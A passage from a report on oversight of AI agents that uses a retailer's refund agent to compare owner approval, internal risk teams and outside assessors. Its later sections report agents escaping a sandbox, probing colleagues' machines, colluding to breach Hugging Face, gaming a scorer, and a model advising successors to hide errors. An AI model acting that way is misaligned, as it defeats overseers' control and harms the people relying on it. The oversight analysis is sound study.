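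Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally fits its data if owners behave differently when they deliberately choose to check something important, as the Gusto engineer does. The evidence is good enough to stop relying on owners for routine approvals, at least where a well-tested classifier is available. It is much weaker on how well an owner reviews ten important decisions a week.

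### How developers describe their own oversight

Interviews give a better picture of what owners do besides clicking through prompts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The developers set limits and standing instructions before a task and planned the work with the agent. They spoke most about reviewing the results and rarely watched the agent work. The researchers suspect they rarely watched because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

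In Wu and colleagues' later survey, by contrast, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Watching may have become more worthwhile as agents took on longer tasks in 2026. Or people may find it easier to tick a box saying they watch than to describe a time they did.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work:

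- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed changes and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month before, on the grounds that every line "looked legit".

The last shortcut is the most worrying for the retailer because it makes review weakest where the owner knows least. The manager might question a refund that breaks her own policy but approve a change to the payment settings without examining it. Some developers were strict, however. One read and approved every line because colleagues would later make decisions that depended on their understanding of the code.

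Seventeen interviews, mostly at one well-resourced company, can't show how common these habits are, and they don't measure how often reviewers catch problems. Agents have also changed since the summer of 2025. Still, Wu and colleagues also found that developers differ in how much freedom they give agents. When developers rated this freedom for 11 kinds of work, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. If the retailer lets each employee choose the approval settings, an agent's freedom will therefore depend heavily on who is on shift. Wu and colleagues suggest that teams set permissions together.

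### Which actions to put to the owner

The manager should make the decisions that depend on something only she knows, such as whether to give a refund outside the written policy, how to read an instruction with two plausible meanings, and whether to approve a payment large enough to affect the department's budget. Similarly, 65% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

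Messages to other people also belong on her list because the agent can't take them back. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. A vendor picked these examples for publication, but the same reasoning applies to the retailer. A reply that admits fault or promises compensation commits the company, and the customer-service manager is a good judge of what such a reply should say.

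The application owner shouldn't have the final say on some requests, such as when the agent requests wider permissions or a payment destination has changed. She may see nothing unusual, and she may want the case closed anyway. Someone with security knowledge and no stake in clearing the queue should decide these requests. The owner can still supply background, such as whether the customer mentioned a new bank account by phone.

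### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan sets out a goal and the steps towards it, which the owner can compare with what she wanted. She also sees it before the agent has done the work, so rejecting it wastes little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, ranks plans and side-by-side previews of changes as the most informative for the user, and the usual prompt, a raw command on a single line, as the least.

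The 39% figure shows that users engage with plans, which they seldom seem to do with commands. It doesn't measure what share of dangerous plans they catch. Anthropic reports no test with such plans, and people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or would have done the job in a different order.

Approving a plan works only if the agent then follows it, and the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews tended to assume that it would. The retailer can have its software enforce the plan. Suppose the agent proposes to refund 30 customers who bought a recalled kettle, up to 80 euros each, to the card that each customer paid with. The manager reads the list, removes two names and approves the rest. The payment system should then refuse any refund that goes to someone not on the list, exceeds 80 euros or goes to a different card. The manager makes one decision that she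 can understand instead of answering 30 prompts, and the software checks the details that she would otherwise have to check for each refund.

Some actions will still need individual approval, and the approval screen should show the effect of each action. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected code changes side by side were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Careful developers may be more likely both to inspect changes and to scrutinise sensitive actions, but a concrete change is easier to judge than a command. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the prompt should also show whether the action can be undone and how. For a refund, it could read "the bank can recall this payment until 18:00".

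Approvals that each look harmless can together cause harm, as with the forty refunds to one account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. The retailer could apply this with little work by displaying the total the agent has already sent to the same account this month.

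### Fewer prompts

Writing rules in advance could spare the application owner some reviewing, but it may let more overreach through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some had set a standing rule for each kind of consequence, while others approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants' standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to the approval screen, where people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

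Firm limits in software are a better starting point. The agent might be allowed to pay small refunds to the original card without asking, up to a daily total, but be technically unable to pay anyone else. A classifier can sort the remaining cases, and the manager can review related ones in a batch, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They also suggest breaks and rotation between tasks. The research doesn't establish a safe number of prompts per shift, but testers were doing very badly after 50, so a queue of hundreds would be hard to justify.

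Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so it isn't good evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future. If the retailer offers a "don't ask again" button, the permission it grants should expire. An agent may also look for another way to do what the reviewer has just refused. One practitioner they interviewed refused several requests and then couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach complied with those refusals. The manager therefore needs two buttons, one to refuse this payment and one to tell the agent to stop trying to compensate this customer.

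### Signs that approval has become a habit

The retailer can see some of this in its records, provided it keeps them. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. Mitchell and colleagues list several signs that a reviewer has stopped reviewing:

- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same.
- Complicated cases take no longer than simple ones.
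- Refusals become rarer as the shift goes on or the work gets more complex.
- The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

If the manager spends eight seconds on a 1,900-euro refund, the same as on a 210-euro one, and hasn't opened a courier's record since Monday, she is probably approving refunds by habit. A growing number of "don't ask again" rules would also suggest this.

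None of these signs is conclusive, since refusals also become rarer when the agent improves. An audit of her approvals or a few planted bad refunds would give a clearer answer. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. If the manager learns that reviews under 20 seconds attract attention, she can leave the screen open while she answers her email. It would be fairer, and probably more useful, to treat the signs as a reason to shorten her queue or give some of the decisions to somebody else.

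## Review by a dedicated internal team

The retailer's risk team could take over the decisions that the customer-service manager shouldn't make alone, such as whether to pay a refund to a card the customer added yesterday. The team gains nothing when a complaint closes quickly, and it didn't write the agent's instructions. But it knows less than the manager does about couriers and coffee machines, so some customers will have to wait while it asks her questions.

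### Separation of duties

Accountants have long held that people should not be the only ones to approve their own work. In a careful accounts department, the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice can't also release the payment. A dishonest clerk would therefore need an accomplice, and a colleague may catch an honest clerk's mistakes. Computer security has a related principle called separation of privilege, which requires two keys, held by different people, for a sensitive operation.

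For the refund agent, this means the product team may propose a higher limit for automatic refunds, but the risk team has to approve it. The risk team shouldn't rewrite the agent's instructions, because it would later be reviewing its own work.

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. This roughly means that reviewers form their own view of the system, answer to a different manager and have a budget that the developers don't control. The retailer's risk team can have largely technical and managerial independence, but only partial financial independence, because its budget comes from the same company.

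Even full independence on these three counts doesn't ensure that the reviewer catches what the agent gets wrong. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why with a formula from older research on software failures. Let *b* be the chance that the agent makes an error on a given case, and *t* the chance that the reviewer would miss that error. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is

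average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the agent are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 refund claims are ordinary and 1,000 depend on a photograph. The agent wrongly pays 90 of the ordinary claims and 210 of those with photographs, or 3% overall. The risk team would miss 10% of errors on ordinary claims and 60% on claims with photographs, which averages 15% across all claims. Multiplying 10,000 claims by 3% and then by 15% gives an estimate of 45 bad refunds getting through. The actual number is 135, made up of 9 ordinary claims and 126 with photographs, because most of the agent's errors are on the claims with photographs, where the team misses the most errors.

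People can also make the same mistakes when they work separately. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem argues that shared mistakes become more common when the maker and the checker rely on the same AI model, or on models with similar training data. He presents this as a hypothesis for systems that the same kind of model builds, defends and tests, because nobody has measured all three roles together.

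If the risk team sorts its flags with the same language model that runs the refund agent, it can miss the same errors as the agent, even with a separate manager and office. A plain rule that compares each claim with the courier's record would fail on different cases. By Ghanem's measure, a reader who sees the agent's verdict before judging the claim isn't independent of it either.

### Model validation in banks

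Banks rely on statistical models for tasks such as estimating whether borrowers will repay, and they have long had people other than the developers check these models. The main American guidance on this was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in 2011. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it on 17 April 2026, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced.

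The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need the knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for their criticism to have an effect. A risk analyst lacks that standing if the product team can ignore her objections, however good her analysis is.

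Validation has several parts, which would look like this for the refund agent:

- To assess conceptual soundness, the risk team examines whether the agent's instructions, data and permissions suit the refund policy.
- For outcomes analysis, it compares past refunds with what later came to light, such as a "lost" parcel that turned up in a resale listing.
- Ongoing monitoring looks for changes in performance, for instance after the retailer starts selling furniture.

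Validation usually comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, the agencies suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely in the meantime. A retailer that wanted its agent running before Christmas could likewise cap each refund at 50 euros at first.

The agencies don't require a separate department. In their view, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. They expect banks to deal with conflicts of interest, including those that arise when developers and validators report to different managers with different incentives. Internal auditors who take part generally judge whether the validation process works rather than repeat it. The retailer's auditors could do the same by examining a sample of the risk team's decisions.

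This guidance isn't binding, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave banks to control such systems through their general risk management, and in April they promised a request for information on the subject.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. US federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean what they used to call artificial intelligence, as Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. It requires nothing new of banks. The OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For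 Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

The framework addresses the review of an agent's actions more directly than the April guidance does. According to the National Law Review's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a designated reviewer should have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or halt what the system does. The OCC also warns against approval that amounts to clicking a button. It ties the amount of human involvement to the consequences of an action, the system's autonomy and whether anyone can reverse the action. By that measure, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

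According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary and a new prompt or a supplier's update can change its behaviour. The retailer's risk team should therefore repeat its checks whenever the product team changes the prompt or the provider changes the model.

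In October, two unnamed people told Reuters that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking banks how they monitor, approve and audit AI agents' actions, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). All three agencies declined to comment.

Supervisors with long experience of models evidently think that having a separate team challenge a model is worth the cost, but their guidance doesn't include figures on what share of errors this catches. The retailer's risk team would also have to both validate systems and review actions, which are different jobs. A validator can spend weeks on a system before it goes live, but someone reviewing a refund may have a customer waiting.

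### The path of a flagged refund

On Tuesday, the agent proposes to refund 380 euros for a food mixer that arrived broken. The customer wants the money sent to a card added on Monday. One of the retailer's rules flags any refund to a card less than 48 hours old, so the payment system holds the money and the case enters the risk team's queue. To write that rule, the risk team had to ask customer service which payment changes are routine, because flagging every replaced card would create too many cases to review. The risk team also needs the product team to keep the hold working when updating the agent.

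An analyst on the risk team first opens the transcript, the order and the account history, and sees that the agent accepted the new card because the customer wrote that the old one had expired. She needs complete transcripts, direct access to the order and courier records, and a written refund policy that includes the exceptions people usually know but don't write down. If she has to request each record from customer service, the department under review controls what she sees.

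The records don't show whether anyone checked the customer's identity. The reviewer notes that she would provisionally refuse, then asks customer service whether a colleague spoke to this customer on Monday and whether an expired card justifies paying a new one without an identity check. Asking "Does this look all right to you?" would hand the decision back to the owner. To get such questions answered, the team needs a named contact, a deputy for when that person is away and an agreed response time, perhaps an hour.

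The reply comes after 40 minutes. Someone did call on Monday, but from a number that isn't on the account, and the policy allows payment to a new card only after an identity check. The analyst refuses the payment and asks for one. The customer-service manager may think this is excessive for a loyal customer, but she has agreed in advance that the team's decision stands unless she appeals it. Her department also has to tell the customer about the delay, without accusing anyone of fraud.

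The analyst then searches for similar cases and finds five other refunds to new cards that week, two of them to the same card. The agent itself may be at fault, so she escalates the matter to the head of risk, who suspends the agent's permission to pay new cards. The product team must provide an engineer who can make that change the same day, and customer service must handle the affected refunds by hand. If the two departments disagree about how long the suspension should last, an executive above both decides.

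Finally, the analyst records which rule raised the flag, what she read, what she asked, the answer, her decision and her reason. Two weeks later, customer service adds whether the customer passed the identity check. The team needs this entry most and will probably find it the hardest to get, because by then the case is closed and nobody is waiting for the result. Without it, the analyst can't learn whether her refusals were right, and the team can't tell whether the 48-hour rule catches fraud or mostly annoys people with new cards.

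### Internal monitoring at OpenAI

AI companies use their own agents, sometimes before anyone else can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described the limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was told to post the results of a public benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions called for publication on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model got out of its restricted environment and published the results there.

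After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions and gave users a clearer view of what the agent was doing. It also added a monitor that examines the whole session, not just single actions. It then restored limited access.

The monitor is software that can pause a session and alert the user, who examines the work and can let it continue if the alarm was false. The application owner is therefore the first person to read an alert. OpenAI doesn't mention a separate team that reads these alerts, although someone with wider authority must have decided to withdraw the model from all users and later restore it. Alerts about a whole session are presumably rarer and more informative than routine permission prompts, so users may give them more thought, but OpenAI published no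 figures on how users respond.

OpenAI also did not say how many sessions, alerts or false alarms there were. To test the monitor, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. In one, the agent explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out. A reviewer from outside the project might have rated the second miss as more severe, since only luck prevented the damage.

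In July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had begun restoring access, but this claim covers only one model in limited use. The Khaleej Times noted in October that agents OpenAI developed were also involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, so the July report doesn't show that the company's agents in general have avoided serious incidents.

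Anthropic's figures come from a classifier and a grading model, so they don't describe a human team's caseload either. The retailer can adopt OpenAI's whole-session monitoring and its practice of turning incidents into tests, but it has to find out for itself how many flags its reviewers will face and how many they will judge correctly.

### Gains and costs for the retailer

The customer-service manager might see one stolen account a year, while a team that handles flags from the refund agent, the gift-card agent and the agent that pays suppliers might see one a week, and its members can discuss their cases with each other. This experience helps only if they learn how their cases turned out, which is why the late entry in the record matters.

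A central team can also apply the same standard to every department. If each department reviews its own agent, one may accept a photograph as proof of damage while another requires the item to be returned. The team could check its own consistency by occasionally giving the same case to two reviewers without telling them. Frequent disagreement would mean that the policy is vague or that one of the reviewers needs training.

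The team's greatest advantage may be that it can see activity across applications. A refund to a new card and a gift card sent to a new address can each look normal to the department handling it, but together they may show that somebody has taken over an account. The team can also act on what it finds. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "singular governance" for cases where one organisation governs all the agents involved and can intervene anywhere among them. This describes the retailer's risk team and its refund and gift-card agents, but it no longer applies once the courier company's agent starts negotiating claims with the retailer's, because the team can't suspend another company's software.

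Review by employees also keeps customers' messages, addresses and payment records inside the company. The retailer should still restrict and log the team's access, since one curious or dishonest analyst who can read every transcript could do a lot of harm.

The most immediate drawback of a separate team is that it can lack context. The analyst who refused payment for the food mixer was probably right, but she would also have refused if a colleague had verified the customer in a shop and forgotten to record it. Each question to customer service then takes time, so an honest customer whose mixer arrived broken waits longer for the money. A separate team may also make the application owner less careful, because she can assume the risk team will catch anything serious. The retailer can limit this by leaving ordinary exceptions with the owner and sending the team only those flags where its independence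 or wider view is useful.

### Reviewer capacity

A reader who spends an average of 12 minutes on each flag can close five an hour. Sending her nearly five an hour would cause long waits, because flags arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. A standard queueing formula gives the average time from flag to decision as 1/(*c* − *a*) hours, where *c* is the number of flags she can close in an hour and *a* is the number that arrive in an hour. The formula assumes a single reader, random arrivals, widely varying reading times and conditions that stay the same long enough for the queue to settle.

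| Flags arriving per hour | Average time from flag to decision |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 1 hour |
| 4.5 | 2 hours |
| 4.9 | 10 hours |
| 5 or more | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

Going from 4 to 4.5 flags an hour adds an eighth to the work but doubles the wait. Although a real queue won't follow the formula exactly, it will also grow sharply as the reader approaches her limit. The retailer therefore has to leave her some idle time if it wants short waits on quiet days and tolerable ones on busy days.

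False alarms can use up much of this capacity. At the 0.4% false alarm rate of Anthropic's classifier, 10,000 agent actions a day would produce about 40 false alarms. Checking them at 12 minutes each would fill a reviewer's eight-hour day, leaving no time to review bad refunds. The rate for refunds may be quite different, so the retailer should measure it before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

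More agents can also produce flags faster than any team can read them. One system-level failure that concerns Reid and colleagues is oversight that is overloaded before people can intervene. In the retailer's case, a faulty update could make the refund agent issue hundreds of odd proposals in an hour. When flags suddenly multiply like this, the first reader needs permission to stop the agent and then examine a sample for a common cause, rather than read the proposals one by one.

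The first sign of an overloaded team is the rising age of its oldest unread flag. This is more revealing than the average age because it exposes the difficult cases that reviewers keep postponing. Reviewers then ask the owner fewer questions, since each question means returning to the case later. They give "checked, OK" as their only reason, or use the same sentence for several cases. Escalations become rare even though the number of flags has risen, because nobody has time to look for connections between cases. A team under pressure may also raise the threshold for a flag, which shortens the queue even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

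If the payment system releases a held refund after 24 hours without a decision, any refund the team is too busy to review is approved automatically, and the log may not distinguish it from one a reviewer approved. For most refunds it would be safer to keep holding the money and tell the customer why. The team can review irreversible payments first and small refunds to the original card last, or stop reviewing those small refunds and rely on the software's limits again.

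### Boeing's internal certifiers

Even a team with enough time can give way to pressure from above. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of checking a new aircraft's design to employees of the manufacturer, who review designs and tests on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. At Boeing, these employees knew the aircraft well, could see the company's data and had formal authority from the FAA, which is most of what the retailer would ask of a risk team.

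Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In its 2020 final report on the aircraft, the US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee published figures from an internal Boeing survey of November 2016. Of the company's FAA-authorised representatives who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

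The survey doesn't show that 39% approved something they shouldn't have, and the respondents may not have been typical. But Boeing had these figures almost two years before the first crash. The second figure may be more worrying, because a company can't correct pressure that its reviewers are afraid to report.

The committee also described cases in which information didn't reach the regulator. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, the flight-control software that later played a part in both crashes, and found the result catastrophic. According to the committee, some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the test but didn't tell the FAA. The representatives had the expertise and the information, so a better screen or more training wouldn't have solved the problem.

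In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which now requires the FAA to approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects for this work. The law also prohibits the manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with these employees' duties and provides for civil penalties.

An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of these employees in a way that reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Some opportunities remained, particularly in salary decisions and in the rankings that determine whom the company would furlough first. The retailer could likewise move its analysts to a different manager and still let someone who wants the refund queue cleared decide their pay.

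Aircraft certifiers judge designs over years and act for a public authority, whereas the retailer's analysts decide on small payments for a private company. The analysts will usually face less pressure, and the consequences of giving in to it will usually be less serious. But they also share an employer with the people whose work they review, and the head of risk may well report to the same executive as the head of customer service.

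Like Boeing, the retailer can ask its analysts whether they have felt pressure to pass something and whether they would worry about reporting it. In a team of five, an anonymous form won't hide who answered, so someone outside their chain of command should ask. The analysts also need a way to report pressure to the board's audit committee without going through the executive who may be causing it.

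## Review by an outside party

A reviewer from another company doesn't depend on the retailer for promotion, although the retailer still pays for the review. Suppose the retailer asks for offers and receives two, both from firms that advertise "independent review of AI agents". One firm would supply ten people, at an hourly rate, to decide flagged refunds at night and on weekends. The other would send two specialists for three weeks to read a sample of transcripts, try to get bad refunds past the risk team and write a report.

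Contracted review and independent assessment are different services. Contracted reviewers decide individual cases under the retailer's rules, as the risk team's analysts do. They could apply a bad rule with perfect accuracy for a year. Independent assessors examine the agent, the people who review it and whether the rules are sound, but even an excellent report won't prevent bad refunds unless somebody at the retailer acts on it.

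### Evidence from moderation and data work

There is little public evidence on how well contracted staff review agents' actions, so the nearest comparison is with older kinds of outsourced work. Other firms employed most of Facebook's content moderators, who decide whether posts break the platform's rules. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company's review teams made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases. This figure combines harmful posts that stayed up with harmless ones that came down, so it doesn't show what share of harmful posts reviewers caught. By 2020, about 15,000 people were reviewing around three million items a day. If all of them worked every day, each would review about 200 items, with 2.4 minutes for each item in an eight-hour shift. The actual time per item was shorter because reviewers had days off.

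Contractors who rate the output of language models also disagree often. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. They had passed a screening test, and two of them agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. A separate group that hadn't taken the test agreed about 77% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have made judgements more consistent. Reviewers who check refunds against a written policy should disagree less, since choosing between two answers is partly a matter of taste, but when they do disagree about whether a refund breaks a rule, at least one of them is wrong.

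A contractor may also use a language model to do the review. In 2023, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL asked 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical research. They estimated that 33% to 46% used a language model to do it. The sample was small, and the task was not payment review. Still, a refund reviewer who pastes a case into a chatbot sends the customer's data to another company. The retailer can require contractors to use computers that block such tools.

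Anthropic's approval experiment is closer to outside review, because its hired testers were more like contracted reviewers than application owners. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. However, the prompts interrupted them while they were trying to finish a coding task, whereas a contracted reviewer only reviews. The result is therefore a poor estimate of what a trained contractor would catch, but it gives the retailer a reason not to assume that paid professionals will be attentive.

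Turnover lowers accuracy more when training takes longer. Suppose six of the ten contracted reviewers leave each year and each replacement needs two months to learn the refund policy. On average, one of the ten is then still learning, and the others spend time answering that person's questions. Suppliers have little reason to advertise their turnover, so the retailer should ask about it before signing. Reviewers may find refund work easier to stay in than content moderation, because refund transcripts are mostly mundane. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators who said that violent and abusive material had damaged their mental health.

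### Which refunds contractors can decide

A moderator can often see everything relevant on one screen, but a refund reviewer has to compare the customer's story with the order, the courier's record and the payment history, any of which may be incomplete. If that takes four minutes, a contractor working at the moderators' pace would have to skip part of it. The two jobs are more alike in their high volume, written policy, steady arrival of new staff and the temptation to measure people by speed.

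Contractors are therefore suited to checks they can make from the records alone. They can refuse a refund when the courier has a signature from the right address, when somebody has already paid for the same parcel, or when the refund would exceed the price. In the case of the coffee machine in the district where the scanners had failed, the delivery record is wrong and only the customer-service manager knows it. Unless she tells the contractor, the contractor will refuse an honest customer's refund.

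The supplier may know things that the retailer doesn't. A firm that reviews refunds for five retailers could notice the same photograph of a cracked water tank in claims against three of them, if its clients allow it to compare cases.

Much depends on the contract. A price per case rewards speed, so the retailer should pay by the hour. The contract should also specify the reviewers' training, require notice when several reviewers leave at once, and let the risk team re-decide a random sample of the contractors' cases each week without seeing the original decisions.

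### Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies used outside assessors before 2026, but in autumn 2026 two of them let assessors work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause serious harm by acting on their own, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, their access was roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for a few categories of information.

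METR can publish its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and isn't limited to one model or question. Neither CNA nor Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives an end date for this work. Other assessors have narrower tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the risk report Anthropic issued in August.

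Anthropic set out four conditions for assessors of the most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Infobae explains that the expertise must include recognising when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to behave as its developers want. Unlike a contracted refund reviewer, an assessor who tests the refund agent needs that skill, because an agent might handle an obvious test case more carefully than a real one.

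OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises each assessor's task. In the table below, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through its training.

| Assessor | Question | Records or systems |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
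| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, and does it point to faults? | The model's internal workings |
| METR | Does OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run show misbehaviour that existing tests missed? | Samples of checkpoints, sessions from training and testing, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's own alignment tests leave out? | The tests that OpenAI runs after the later stages of training |

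Apollo, a research organisation that studies deception by AI models, will send six people for four months. They will test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors:

- Training didn't reward subversion.
- Demanding tests and deliberate provocation don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
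- If a model reasoned its way to subversion, somebody could detect that reasoning.

Apollo plans one report on the incentives in training and another on the remaining claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the records include code, rewards and reasoning from training runs, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. ITPro gives no team sizes for the other three assessors.

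METR can choose its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. The two have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's role is harder to classify because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. An outside specialist can be very useful in that role, but a company that wants an independent judgement of its safety needs an assessor whose job is to give one.

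Critics of the programme told Boise State Public Radio that the access is much narrower than OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Both companies' arrangements are also too new to have much of a record. The published terms describe what the assessors intend to examine, but not how many problems this kind of review finds.

### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

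Developers used to call in outside reviewers after most of the training, shortly before release. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that specialists consider this inadequate because it misses misbehaviour during training and a company's internal use of a model. Apollo based its work at OpenAI on this argument, and three of its four claims are about something other than a model's test performance.

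Tests of a finished model may not show how it behaves otherwise. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so a clean result might mean only that the model recognised the test. Training records provide a different kind of evidence. If training repeatedly rewarded a model for answers that hid a mistake, an assessor can find this in the rewards, even if the finished model admits its mistakes whenever a tester is watching. UA.News mentions a case from OpenAI's own findings, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

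The other part is timing. A company's staff may use a model for months before the public can, so a review just before release comes too late for anything the model did in those months. METR made the same point in a January 2025 post, arguing that testing before deployment isn't an adequate framework for managing the risk.

Developers can object that outsiders will never understand a training run as well as the people who ran it, and Apollo Research concedes this. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, takes different skills from building a product, and that one outside group can develop those skills and use them at several companies. Apollo also admits that this works only if such reviews become normal practice, since a group with a single client cannot compare companies. Its argument seems reasonable for spotting patterns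 that recur across companies, but the assessor will still need to ask the engineers about details specific to one company.

The retailer doesn't train its own language model, but its agent also changes over time. An assessor who tests the current version may find that it opens the courier's record every time. But the stored prompts might show that for six weeks last autumn the agent was instructed to "resolve delivery complaints at first contact", and the ledger might show that it then paid almost everyone who complained. The assessor therefore needs old versions of the prompt as well as the current agent.

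### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's most detailed public review of real agent actions came before either company's autumn programme. In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by writing to a shared store of software packages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

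Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, instead of the two originally planned. OpenAI invited them back after they asked how it had assembled the data, and again after they pointed out gaps. Their transcripts came almost entirely from the week of 7 to 13 July. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

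The outside reviewers explained the attack differently from earlier reports. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI had said that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the exercises. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had exercises that could not be solved as intended. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway, but wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. A reviewer who saw one command at a time could hardly have discovered this, because the evidence was spread across messages among hundreds of agents over several days.

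#### How much of the activity the investigators saw

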